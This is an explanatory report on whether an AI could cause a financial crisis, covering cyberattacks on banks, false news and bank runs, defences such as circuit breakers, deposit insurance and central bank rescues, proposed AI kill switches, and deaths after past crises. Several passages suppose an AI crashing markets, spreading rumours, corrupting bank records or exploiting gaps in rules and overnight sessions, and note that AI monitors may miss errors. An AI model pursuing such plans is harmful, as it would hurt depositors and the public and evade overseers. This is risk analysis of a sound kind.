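European officials have recently sounded less confident about the defenders. *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a 16 November European Central Bank publication warning that attacks could become cheaper and faster while protection became more expensive, and that even banks with strong security faced risks because they did not all have equal access to advanced models. On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

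The balance may well differ between firms. A large bank with early access to the best models could become harder to attack, while a small supplier with old software becomes easier to attack. Many banks may share that supplier, so an attack on it could still harm the stronger banks.

### False news about public events

Spreading false news takes much less technical skill than attacking a bank. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow fell by about 1% in roughly two minutes, and the S&P 500 companies briefly lost about $136 billion in market value. Trading programs that read headlines probably did some of the selling. The agency and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes.

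A similar hoax ten years later had a smaller effect. On 22 May 2023, a picture that seemed to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. It was probably made with AI, and one account that shared it was posing as Bloomberg. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, after local officials said there had been no explosion.

Both stories were easy to disprove, because anyone near the buildings could see they were undamaged. An AI could invent something that takes longer to check, such as a secret government decision, and support it with fake documents and hundreds of apparently independent accounts. AI traders might also make the initial fall deeper, since the LLMs in one experiment sold their whole position after reading a single false headline. But once investors learn a story is false, they can profit by buying at the lower price. For the damage to last, lenders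 would have to force other investors to sell, which would take a much larger or longer fall than 1% for a few minutes.

### Rumours about banks

A false rumour about a bank is more dangerous because it can become true if enough people believe it. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of deposits and $6 billion of capital. It holds $10 billion in cash, and the rest of its assets are loans that it could sell quickly for only 80% of their value. If a rumour makes customers withdraw $40 billion, the bank has to sell loans worth $37.5 billion to raise the $30 billion it lacks. It loses $7.5 billion on the sale, which is more than its capital, so a bank that was sound when the rumour began is now insolvent.

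The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows how quickly depositors can withdraw their money. The bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Many of its customers were technology start-ups that shared investors. They warned one another on Twitter and in private group chats, and could move their money online. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). This was about a quarter of the bank's deposits. In 2008 Washington Mutual, a larger bank, lost about $17 billion in deposits over ten days.

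Social media made this run faster, but the bad news about the bank was true. It had large losses on its bonds, and most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money. The case is strong evidence that a run can now happen within a day, but much weaker evidence that a false rumour could ruin a sound bank, especially one with many small, insured depositors.

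In 2025 the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper tried to measure whether invented stories could have the same effect by showing people in the UK examples of AI-made rumours about banks. According to the technology publication Tech Monitor, 33.6% of the 500 people polled said they were extremely likely to move their money after seeing the rumours, and another 27.2% said they were somewhat likely to.

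The researchers then projected that 1,000 advertisements would lead at least 405 people to withdraw their money. At an average balance of £8,267, withdrawals would total about £3.3 million, or as much as £10.7 million if people shared the story. They concluded that every £10 spent on advertising could move up to £1 million of deposits.

This projection depends heavily on people doing what they told the researchers they would do. Moving your money is harder than saying you would, because you need another account and have to decide that the story is credible. Survey participants also pay attention to what they are shown, whereas most people scroll past online advertisements. If only one person in 100 acted, 1,000 advertisements would move about £83,000 instead of £3.3 million. In real life, the bank would also deny the story, and customers might see the denial before acting.

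The amounts are also small compared with a serious run. To remove £10 billion from a bank, a campaign would have to persuade about 1.2 million customers with average balances to withdraw everything. An average balance is well within the British deposit insurance limit, so these customers would have little to fear even if the story were true. Companies and wealthy people with uninsured deposits could remove the same amount in far fewer transactions, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. But a survey of ordinary residents is weak evidence of how these depositors would react to a rumour.

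Most banks have not said how they would respond. Woody Malouf, head of financial crime at the financial technology company Revolut, told Reuters he thought an industry-wide event of this kind was unlikely but possible. The researchers recommended that banks monitor social media alongside withdrawals to see whether a rumour was affecting customers. AI could help with this monitoring too, but a bank might have only hours to respond.

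A rumour would be most convincing during a real cyberattack. Customers who are locked out of their accounts can't easily tell whether their bank has a technical fault or is running out of money, and an AI could send each of them a plausible false explanation. Nobody has documented a crisis caused by combining a cyberattack with rumours in this way.

A hoax about an explosion would normally cause only a brief fall in prices, because it ends once someone checks. A rumour about a bank may survive a denial, but a sound bank can usually outlast it if it can borrow enough cash. A rumour would therefore probably cause a lasting crisis only if banks were already weak. If an attacker corrupted the records of a large bank, or of a supplier that many banks use, neither a denial nor a loan would restore them. Such an attack therefore has the best chance of causing a crisis that lasts for weeks, but it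 is much harder to carry out than a hoax.

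## How well can authorities stop a crash from spreading?

Authorities can often pause a crash or undo part of it, which nobody can do with an explosion. Exchanges can stop trading and cancel some completed trades. Governments can guarantee deposits, and central banks can lend or spend huge sums to keep banks and markets working. These defences are the best reason to doubt that an AI could do mass harm through finance, because a crash would have to get past several of them before it did much damage to the wider economy.

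### Pausing trading

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far too fast. American exchanges, including the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987. These circuit breakers now depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. The table gives the current thresholds from NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024).

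| Fall in the S&P 500 | When the rule applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| 13% | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| 20% | Any time in the trading day | Trading stops until the next day |

The first two pauses can each happen only once a day. According to *What is Circuit Breakers?*, a guide from the broker moomoo, the market-wide rules stopped trading only once before 2020, in October 1997. They stopped it four times in March 2020, always at the lowest threshold.

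A trading pause works best against a crash that depends on speed, because it gives buyers time to arrive and lets people check whether a headline is true. But it does not change what investors owe, so a fund whose lender wants $40 million still has to find the money when trading resumes. In March 2020, trading paused four times within ten days, and share prices kept falling until the Federal Reserve intervened on a much larger scale.

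A badly designed circuit breaker can make a crash worse. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. Investors had probably rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from selling. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening.

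American exchanges also limit how far a single share can move from its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops, usually for five minutes. According to the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, these limits apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. and do not cover options. The pauses can also make it hard for traders to value funds that hold the paused shares, as happened on 24 August 2015, when the limits caused almost 1,300 pauses.

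### Cancelling trades

Exchanges can cancel trades made at obviously wrong prices. After the flash crash of 2010 they cancelled more than 20,000 trades, including sales of shares for a cent. All were at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, so an investor who had sold at 40% below the earlier price did not get the shares back.

The exchanges were also strict with Knight Capital in 2012. They cancelled its trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%, and Knight had to bear its losses on the rest. Exchanges are strict because if they often cancelled trades that sellers regretted, investors would have less reason to buy during a crash, when buyers are most needed.

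Cancelling trades can still stop a chain of failures. In March 2022 the price of nickel more than doubled within hours, to over $100,000 a tonne, as traders who had bet on a fall rushed to buy. The London Metal Exchange cancelled about $12 billion of that day's trades and shut its nickel market for just over a week. If the trades had stood, its clearinghouse would have had to demand almost $20 billion from member firms, and the exchange believed several would have failed. Investors who lost their profits sued unsuccessfully.

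An AI that crashed a market for profit would face the same risk of an exchange canceling its winning trades. An attacker who only wanted to cause damage would not care about the lost profit, but canceling the trades would still undo some of the damage.

### Closing the exchange

If a short pause isn't enough, authorities can close an exchange for days or months. The New York Stock Exchange closed on 31 July 1914, as war broke out in Europe, to stop European investors from selling their American shares and taking the proceeds home in gold. Share trading resumed on 12 December, with minimum prices. During the closure, some brokers traded shares in the street nearby.

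After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the New York Stock Exchange stayed closed until 17 September. The Dow fell 7.1% on the day it reopened and 14.3% over the week, but by early November it had returned to its pre-attack level. The closure gave firms time to repair their offices and telephone lines, and the Federal Reserve time to supply cash before investors could sell, but it did not prevent the fall.

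People still need money while a stock market is closed. A fund that has to repay its investors will sell whatever it still can, such as bonds or foreign shares, so the selling may move to other markets. A four-month closure like the one in 1914 would probably do far more damage today, because many more people now depend on funds that promise to return their money within days.

### Protecting depositors

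Deposit insurance guarantees a customer's money up to a limit of $250,000 per bank in the United States and £120,000 in the UK. It is unusually effective against false news about banks because it protects most customers even if nobody disproves the story.

Deposit insurance still leaves companies with large balances a reason to rush to withdraw their money, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Two days after that bank failed, the US government promised to protect all depositors there and at Signature Bank, whatever the size of their accounts. Authorities can extend the guarantee in an emergency, but this promise came too late to save either bank.

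Deposit insurance also doesn't protect hedge funds or other borrowers that don't take deposits, and it pays out only when a bank fails. Breeden pointed out in June that this protection, like the debt large banks must issue so authorities can use it to absorb losses, is meant for financial failures. She asked what the equivalent would be if a cyberattack stopped a bank from working.

### Central bank backstops

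A central bank can create its own currency, so it can lend or buy assets on a scale that no private investor can match. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors sold even US government bonds to raise cash. The Federal Reserve bought about $1 trillion of these bonds in roughly three weeks. On 23 March it promised to buy as many as needed, and said it would buy company bonds too. The S&P 500 stopped falling that day, 34% below its February peak, and set a new record in August.

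The Federal Reserve ended up buying only about $14 billion of company bonds and funds that held them. Its promise helped more than the purchases did, because it convinced other investors that it was safe to lend. But the promise could not reopen restaurants or factories, and American unemployment rose to almost 15% in April.

In September 2022 the Bank of England had to stop a loop of forced selling in gilts, which are British government bonds. Many pension funds had borrowed against their gilts. When the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, gilt prices fell. Lenders then demanded more cash from the funds, which sold gilts to raise it. Five days after the announcement, the Bank offered to buy gilts, up to £5 billion a day and £65 billion in total. It bought £19.3 billion of gilts, which gave the funds time to raise cash in other ways, and had sold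 them all at a profit by January 2023.

This operation ended the forced selling, but investors still worried about the government plans that had triggered it. The average rate on a new two-year fixed mortgage rose above 6% in October, and the prime minister resigned that month.

### The fall in AI shares in November 2026

A recent fall in share prices shows how large ordinary losses can get without causing a financial crisis. Democrats won control of Congress in the US midterm elections on 3 November, and voters in several places approved measures to slow data centre construction. Two days later, American shares lost roughly $3 trillion, according to *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026), published that afternoon. An index of chipmakers fell by as much as 11% during the day.

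The S&P 500 had closed at 7,689 on 4 November, so a fall to about 7,150 would have triggered a pause in trading. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the index fell 4.4%. That left it at about 7,350. Four of the index's 11 sectors were up when Gioino wrote, so investors were not selling everything.

On 6 November, South Korea's main share index dropped more than 8% within minutes of opening, and the exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes. This was the exchange's tenth use of a circuit breaker that year, according to the Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The repeated pauses had evidently not ended the market's volatility.

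The Bank of England found some forced or automatic selling behind these falls. Some hedge funds had amplified the fall in AI shares by cutting their leverage. In South Korea, funds that promise a multiple of the market's daily return had made recent falls worse. Suppose such a fund has $100 million of investors' money and promises double the return, so it holds $200 million of shares. If shares fall by 8%, it loses $16 million, leaving $84 million of investors' money and $184 million of shares. To hold twice its investors' money again, it must cut its holding to $168 million by selling $16 million of shares into a falling market.

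The effects on other markets were limited, though, and British banks had enough capital to keep lending even if the economy did much worse than expected. This is good evidence that markets can lose trillions of dollars without causing a crisis, even when some funds have to sell. It is weaker evidence about a deliberate attack, because investors knew why prices were falling, payment systems were working, and nobody was trying to get around the defences. The Bank also warned that a larger fall could force international investors to sell government bonds and other assets, and that several weaknesses in the financial system might cause trouble at once.

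### What could defeat these defences?

Exchanges publish their rules, so an AI could learn which hours and markets the rules do not cover and plan accordingly. Officials' decisions during a crisis would be harder to plan for. Investors could not have learned from any published rule that the London Metal Exchange would cancel a whole day's nickel trades, or that the Federal Reserve would buy company bonds.

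An attacker could also strike several markets at once. Circuit breakers are mostly national. *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a guide by the law firm Sidley, noted that the United States had no market-wide circuit breaker for derivatives, contracts whose value depends on another asset, though some futures exchanges stop trading when the stock market does. Central banks cooperate more closely. In spring 2020 the Federal Reserve supplied foreign central banks with almost $450 billion, which they lent to banks that needed dollars. A shortage of money in several countries would therefore be easier to handle than simultaneous cyberattacks, which would require skilled people to repair each system.

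Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock, and no authority can pause trading on every exchange. Late on a Friday in October 2025, the United States threatened new tariffs, and within roughly a day crypto exchanges had forcibly closed about $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money. Banks suffered little harm, partly because they had lent little to the people who lost money.

ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported that several American exchanges would also extend their hours, trading shares 23 hours a day, five days a week, from 6 December. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets weaker limits on price falls for the new session, which runs from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. A share can normally fall up to 20% below its official close or its last trade by 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower. A share that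 closed at $100 and then traded at $95 could fall to $76 overnight. Trading does not pause automatically when a share reaches the limit, but the exchange that lists the share can stop trading in it until morning.

Overnight sessions usually have fewer buyers, but private venues already offered overnight trading, and it made up only 0.8% of American trading in the second quarter of 2026. Most lenders also wouldn't react to an overnight fall in prices unless it lasted into the day.

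Public debt could limit a rescue too, as the Bank of England warned in November. The interest rates that several rich countries pay on their bonds are near their highest in almost 20 years. A central bank can still create money, but this is riskier when inflation is high or investors have lost confidence in the government itself. Ireland could not create its own currency when its government guaranteed about €440 billion of bank debts and deposits in 2008, more than twice the country's annual output. Two years later it had to borrow €67.5 billion from other European countries and the International Monetary Fund.

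Nor would money restore a bank's lost payment records, which a deposit insurer would also need before it could pay customers the right amounts.

People may also be too slow to supervise AI agents. Breeden said that having a person approve every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic". The Bank of England said that even agents working as intended could speed up withdrawals and sales, leaving authorities less time to act. In 2022 the Bank had five days to prepare its purchases of gilts. If agents caused a run on the same scale in an afternoon, officials would have to prepare the rescue in advance or rely on automatic controls.

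### New defences under discussion

One possible control is a market-wide kill switch. European rules already require firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. In June, Breeden asked whether authorities also needed a switch that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Unlike a circuit breaker, such a switch might stop only the AI agents and act before prices fell far.

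A switch for stopping AI agents would have problems of its own. To stop only the agents, authorities would have to know which orders came from them, and the Bank of England has called for ways to trace which agent acted, on whose behalf and with what permission. Some agents might be the market's main buyers, so stopping them could deepen the fall. An attacker who took control of the switch could shut the market. Automatic limits on each agent may be safer, and they prevented the crashes in the simulated market with 400 LLM traders.

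The kill switch is still an idea for research. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reported that the Bank was exploring it. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described Breeden's speech as a potential shift after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Breeden said only that better governance and accountability rules "may be needed".

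Breeden suggested that one bank might take over another's basic functions after a cyberattack. She based this on Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, which began in 2022, when Russian attacks were causing blackouts. Banks agreed to keep open a shared network of branches with their own power and communications, and to let one another's customers withdraw cash from their machines. A cyberattack could be harder to work around because, unlike a blackout, it may damage a bank's records. The second bank would need a recent, reliable copy of those records to know how much each customer could withdraw.

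The Bank of England wants firms to be able to restore data from backups that nobody can alter, and to rebuild their main systems from scratch or switch to separate ones. It is also working with the industry to decide which financial activities must continue after a severe disruption, starting with payments and the settlement of gilt trades. These measures would be the most useful defence against an attack on records, but many firms would have to pay for systems they may never use.

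The Financial Stability Board (FSB) took a broader approach in a consultation published on 10 June. It proposed 12 "sound practices" for managing AI, cyber risk and outside suppliers, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported that the board "strongly" encouraged firms' directors to consider safeguards, but this is only advice. FSB (2026) also asked whether the practices were flexible enough for newer types of AI, and invited more examples from firms other than banks. These firms matter because they include hedge funds, which did some of the selling in November.

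The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* noted that human review has limits when a bank uses many agents. An AI monitor could keep up with them, but it might miss the same errors they do. If the monitor and the trading agents all treated a false headline as true, the monitor would not flag sales based on it.

In January, the British Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms and markets, of exposing the public to "potential serious harm" by taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The committee wanted them to run stress tests specifically about AI. It also wanted the finance ministry, HM Treasury, to designate major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would let regulators oversee the services these companies provide to the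 financial sector.

The Bank rejected the accusation in April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) cited the Bank's surveys of firms, analysis of AI scenarios and work on simulating AI traders. She agreed that stress tests were valuable, but planned to include AI in the Bank's wider programme and did not commit to a separate AI test. She wrote that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, though this could change quickly.

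The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, then directed most of her criticism at the Treasury. Bruce (2026) quoted her in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* as saying that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but that she was perplexed by the Treasury's "apparent inertia". The Bank was right that there was little sign of immediate danger from AI trading, and in November it still found only limited use of agents in the most important parts of the system. But the committee had good reason to want faster preparation, because officials would have little time to write new rules once a crisis began. Less than three months after her letter, Breeden expressed doubts about the existing rules, which brought the Bank and the committee closer together.

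On 17 November the Treasury designated five more suppliers as critical third parties. The Bank of England welcomed the decision but judged that the regime would only partly address some of the risks from advanced AI. The regime is meant to deal with failures and disruptions at suppliers, so it would do little about thousands of AI agents that were all working properly and sold at the same moment.

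## How much would a financial crisis harm people?

Authorities have sometimes failed to stop a crash from becoming a crisis, so researchers can study how crises affect people. In rich countries, crises have cost millions of people their jobs or homes, but the overall death rate has usually not risen. Infants in poor countries have fared worse. The greatest harm may have come indirectly, through politics.

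### Deaths in rich countries

American life expectancy rose from 57.1 years in 1929 to 63.3 in 1932, during the worst economic collapse in the country's modern history. *Life and death during the Great Depression* (Tapia Granados and Diez Roux, 2009) compared death rates with economic growth from 1920 to 1940. Death rates tended to rise in boom years such as 1923 and 1936–37, and fall in recessions. This was true at all ages and for every major cause of death examined except suicide, which accounted for less than 2% of deaths.

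The two researchers suggested several reasons for this but did not test them. In a boom, people work longer hours, sleep less, and drink and smoke more. Firms also hire inexperienced workers, who have more accidents, and the air is dirtier.

The gain of 6.2 years exaggerates any benefit of the Depression, because life expectancy had already been rising for decades and was roughly a year lower in 1929 than in 1927. Bruckner, Ima and colleagues (2018), in *Race and life expectancy in the United States in the Great Depression*, used the trend from 1900 to 1929 to project a plausible range for the 1930s. Actual life expectancy stayed within this range for the population as a whole and rose above it only for nonwhite Americans, perhaps because fewer black people were leaving the South. So the Depression probably didn't shorten the average American's life, and it may not have lengthened it.

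National averages could hide harm in the places where banks failed, so *Banking crises and mortality during the Great Depression* (Stuckler, Meissner and colleagues, 2012) compared deaths in 114 cities with the number of banks that had suspended business in each state. More suspensions were associated with more suicides and fewer road deaths, but had no clear effect on 30 other causes of death. This comparison would miss any harm that affected all states equally.

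*Great depression did not significantly improve life expectancy in the USA* (London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, 2011) suggests that New Deal spending and the ban on alcohol, which lasted until 1933, prevented many deaths. It contrasts this with eastern Europe in the 1990s, where death rates rose sharply during economic depressions. Russian men's life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994. This is weak evidence about financial crises, because the Soviet state had collapsed and many men were drinking heavily, but it shows that an economic collapse can coincide with a very large number of deaths.

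The best modern evidence comes from the recession that followed the crisis of 2007–08. *Lives versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) compared 741 local labour markets in the United States, some of which had much larger rises in unemployment than others. For every percentage point that unemployment rose, the age-adjusted death rate fell by about 0.5%. National unemployment rose by 4.6 points, which implies a 2.3% fall in the death rate, and the effect lasted at least ten years. About 2.4 million Americans died each year at the time, so this would mean roughly 55,000 fewer deaths a year.

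About three-quarters of the people whose deaths the recession postponed were 65 or older. Few of them had lost a job, so extra free time can't explain most of the effect. Factories and traffic produced less pollution, and the cleaner air explains at least a fifth of the effect and possibly all of it. When the economists surveyed more than 300 experts, only 27% predicted that the recession would have reduced deaths, while half predicted an increase.

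These results are hard to apply to a crisis caused by AI. Like the study of Depression-era banks, this one compares places within a country, so it can't detect harm from a nationwide shock, such as a stock market collapse. Finkelstein and colleagues also cite a study of almost three dozen countries over 200 years, which found that small recessions were associated with fewer deaths but large ones with more. A crisis bad enough to count as a catastrophe would bring a large recession.

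### Suicides

Suicide is the main exception to the reassuring pattern. According to *Can we expect an increased suicide rate due to Covid-19?*, American suicides increased by 22.8% between 1928 and 1932. *The Cycle of Suicide Across U.S. History* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that the suicide rate averaged more than 17 per 100,000 people during the Depression. In a country of about 125 million people, a 22.8% increase means roughly 4,000 more suicides a year.

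The most widely cited estimate for the crisis of 2007–08 is at least 10,000 extra suicides in the European Union, Canada and the United States by 2010. It comes from *Economic suicides in the Great Recession in Europe and North America* (Reeves, McKee and Stuckler, 2014), which added up regional estimates. The paper estimated about 7,950 extra suicides in Europe and 240 in Canada by comparing suicide rates after 2007 with the 2007 rate. Its American figure of about 4,750 came from an earlier study, which measured the increase beyond the previous trend.

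The American figure is doubtful. Harper (2017), in *The Great Recession and suicide*, pointed out that suicides among middle-aged Americans were already rising before the recession. He projected separate trends for men and women of different ages, adjusted for the seasons, and expected 57,140 suicides during the recession. The actual number was 482 lower, at 56,658, with a margin of error from about 2,100 fewer to 900 more. Finkelstein and colleagues also found that suicides fell in the places where unemployment rose most.

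The evidence is stronger in some other countries. *Medium-term impact of the economic crisis on mortality*, a study of Greece, found that the suicide rate grew by 7.8% a year after 2009, compared with 1.6% before, while the overall death rate kept falling. But Reeves and colleagues found no significant change in Austria or Sweden. They suggest that help finding work can weaken the link between unemployment and suicide, so the number of deaths in a future crisis would depend partly on how governments treated people who lost their jobs.

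### Infant deaths in poor countries

Families in poor countries have less to fall back on when they lose income, and their governments may cut health care just when more people need it. During a crisis in Peru in the late 1980s, public spending on health fell by more than half. Spending fell much less in Indonesia in 1997–98, partly because foreign donors gave more, and infant deaths rose much less than in Peru.

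In *How Many More Infants Are Likely to Die in Africa*, World Bank economists Friedman and Schady (2009) estimated how many infant deaths the global financial crisis would cause in sub-Saharan Africa. They used surveys in which women had listed all their children and any who had died, covering about 639,000 births in 30 countries. They compared infant deaths in years when a country's income per person was above or below its trend. When income was 1% lower, roughly 0.3 to 0.5 more infants died per 1,000 births. The result was similar when they compared children of the same mother, so a change in which women were having children probably doesn't explain it.

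The economists then applied this relationship to 2009. Economic growth in the region looked likely to fall from 4.9% to 2.5%, a drop of 2.4 percentage points. If each point of lost growth leads to 0.4 more deaths per 1,000 births, the drop leads to about one more death per 1,000. About 30 million children are born in the region each year, so this rough calculation gives about 29,000 more deaths. Friedman and Schady did their own calculation country by country and also considered deeper recessions.

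| Economic growth in 2009 | Estimated extra infant deaths |
|---|---|
| As the IMF forecast in April 2009 | 28,000–49,000 |
| 6% below trend in every country | 61,000–166,000 |
| 10% below trend in every country | 101,000–322,000 |

The highest figures come from assuming that a deep recession does more harm per point of lost income than a shallow one. In the surveys, this was true for girls but not for boys, and nearly all the extra deaths in the deepest recessions were among girls. Friedman and Schady could not explain why, but families may protect their sons first when money runs short.

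All these figures are projections from past downturns, and nobody counted the deaths. A more optimistic forecast of growth reduced the main estimate to 16,000–23,000. UNICEF's *Impact of food and financial crises on child mortality* estimated that the slowdown alone caused 27,000 extra child deaths in the region. But harvests were good, and governments and donors spent more on health. With these included, UNICEF's model gave 15,000 fewer child deaths than it would have without any of these changes.

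Early estimates of the toll were much higher. Oxfam Australia's *Global meltdown hits world's poor hardest* quotes a preliminary World Bank analysis that predicted 1.4 to 2.8 million extra infant deaths in developing countries by 2015 if the crisis continued. Another estimate put the toll in Africa at 700,000, but the World Bank's *Infant mortality rates in Africa will increase by 30,000-50,000* explains that this assumed a 22% fall in output, which soon looked unlikely. Estimating how many people a new crisis would kill therefore requires first estimating how far incomes in poor countries would fall.

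Baird, Friedman and Schady's *Aggregate Income Shocks and Infant Mortality* (2011) found that the link between income and infant deaths extends beyond Africa, using data on 1.7 million births in 59 developing countries. An earlier version, *Infant mortality over the business cycle in the developing world* (2007), suggested that large falls in income might have caused more than a million extra infant deaths since 1980. This rough estimate counted every large economic contraction, including any that began with a war, a drought or a fall in export prices. It still suggests that many infants could die if an AI caused a deep recession in many poor countries at once.

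Financial crises push far more people into poverty than they kill. In 2010, the World Bank's *Economic Crises Taking a Toll on Children* reported that millions more people were probably in poverty because of the financial crisis and higher food and fuel prices. The crisis slowed a long decline in poverty but did not reverse it, and the number of people in extreme poverty was still expected to fall from 1.4 billion in 2005 to 920 million in 2015.

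### Why 1929 and 2008 were worse than 1987

No recession followed the record fall in share prices in October 1987, and banks kept lending. After the 1929 crash, thousands of American banks failed and depositors repeatedly rushed to withdraw their money.

Bank panics reduce lending even by the banks that survive, because a bank that fears a run holds more cash and makes fewer loans. Mitchener and Richardson's *Bank Lending and Deposit Crunches during the Great Depression* estimates that withdrawals from surviving banks during panics explain about a third of the fall in American bank lending between 1929 and 1932, more than twice the share it attributes to bank failures. Unemployment eventually reached 23%, according to Scientific American's *When the Economy Is in the Red*.

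In 2008, banks became afraid to lend even to one another because they had lost so much on mortgages and related investments. Firms and households then struggled to borrow, and the recession spread around the world. Stock market crashes made people poorer and more cautious in both 1929 and 2008, but the loss of credit helps explain why the recessions were so deep.

An AI that made share prices plunge for an afternoon would therefore be unlikely to cause much hunger or unemployment. A series of bank runs could do so even if few banks failed, so counting failed banks would understate the danger of false rumours. But most ordinary depositors in rich countries now have deposit insurance, which Americans did not have in 1929.

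### From crisis to extremism

Financial crises can also change who governs. In *The political aftermath of financial crises*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) studied more than 800 elections and more than 100 financial crises in 20 democracies between 1870 and 2014. On average, the far-right vote rose by about a third in the five years after a crisis, for example from 6% to about 8%. Governments also had smaller majorities and parliaments became more divided, which made it harder to deal with the crisis.

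The economists found no such effects after ordinary recessions, or after severe economic shocks that did not involve a financial crisis. This suggests that voters are reacting to more than lost income, and perhaps are angry at bankers or at governments that rescue them. But countries that have financial crises may differ from other countries in ways that also help extremists, so the comparison can't prove that the crises caused the change.

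A study of Germany provides better evidence of cause and effect. In July 1931 the collapse of Danatbank, one of the country's largest banks, set off a national banking crisis. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2022) uses records of bank branches and of which firms used which bank to compare places that had depended heavily on Danatbank with places that had not. The Nazi vote rose more in places where the bank's failure hit harder.

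The increase was larger in cities with a history of anti-Semitism, so the economic shock seems to have done the most political damage where people already had a group to blame. Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi propaganda blamed Jewish bankers for the crisis. After the Nazis took power, pogroms and deportations were also more common in places the bank's failure had affected.

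Comparing places within Germany shows where Danatbank's failure helped the Nazis, but not whether they would have come to power without it. Their share of the national vote had already risen from 2.6% in 1928 to 18.3% in September 1930, ten months before the bank collapsed. It reached 37.3% in July 1932, then fell to 33.1% in November. President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor two months later, on the advice of conservative politicians who thought they could control him.

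Crises can push politics in other directions too. American voters responded to the Depression by electing Franklin Roosevelt. In Indonesia, the financial crisis of 1997–98 led to riots in which about 1,000 people died, many of them in attacks on districts where ethnic Chinese people lived and traded. President Suharto resigned after 32 years in power, and the country became a democracy.

### From extremism to war

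The evidence for the next step, from extremism to war, is much weaker. Germany is the standard example, but a banking crisis was only one of many causes of the Second World War. Hitler also had to come to power, destroy German democracy, rebuild the army and choose to invade his neighbours, and other governments had to fail to stop him. We can't tell from one case how often financial crises lead to war.

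Other cases give mixed evidence on whether economic crises lead to war. Argentina's military government invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 during a severe economic crisis, perhaps partly to win back public support, and about 900 people died in the war. The financial crisis of 2007–08 was much larger and was not followed by a war between major powers. The First World War began without a global financial crisis, although the approach of war caused a panic in markets.

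This uncertainty matters because even a tiny chance of a world war could outweigh all the other deaths from a crisis. The Second World War killed about 70 million people. If a financial crisis raised the chance of a war like that by one in 1,000, it would add 70,000 expected deaths, more than Friedman and Schady's main estimate of infant deaths in 2009. An increase of one in 100,000 would add 700. There are too few past cases to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

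Causing a financial crisis would also be a very unreliable way for an AI to start a war. After the crisis, it would have to wait years for voters and politicians in several countries to make mistakes that lead to war.

### If payments failed for weeks

In all these crises, most people could still pay for food. A long failure of the payment system would be much worse. An attacker might cause one by corrupting the records of several large banks. Farms and factories could still produce food and medicine, but shops might be unable to pay their suppliers, and the suppliers might be unable to pay for fuel.

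No modern country has had a complete failure of this kind, but some have gone without normal banking for a long time. A labour dispute closed Ireland's main banks for more than six months in 1970, yet the economy kept growing. People paid with cheques that nobody could cash until the banks reopened. Shopkeepers and pub owners accepted them because they knew their customers well enough to judge who would pay.

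In the summer of 2015, Greece closed its banks for three weeks to stop a run and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. Importers had trouble paying foreign suppliers, but people could still use bank cards within the country, and there was no general food shortage.

Both cases are encouraging, but neither involved the hardest part of the problem, which is wrong or missing bank records. The banks' records were intact, so people had good reason to expect their money back. Without reliable records, a shopkeeper couldn't know whether a cheque would ever be worth anything. Shops today also know less about their customers than an Irish pub did in 1970, carry less spare stock and rely more on electronic payments.

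A failure of payments can affect health care. In February 2024, a cyberattack disabled Change Healthcare, a company that processes insurance claims and payments for American hospitals and pharmacies. Some patients had to pay the full price of their medicine or go without it. In a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, about three-quarters said the attack had directly affected patient care. The disruption lasted for weeks, even though hospitals could still use the rest of the banking system and the company's owner lent them billions of dollars.

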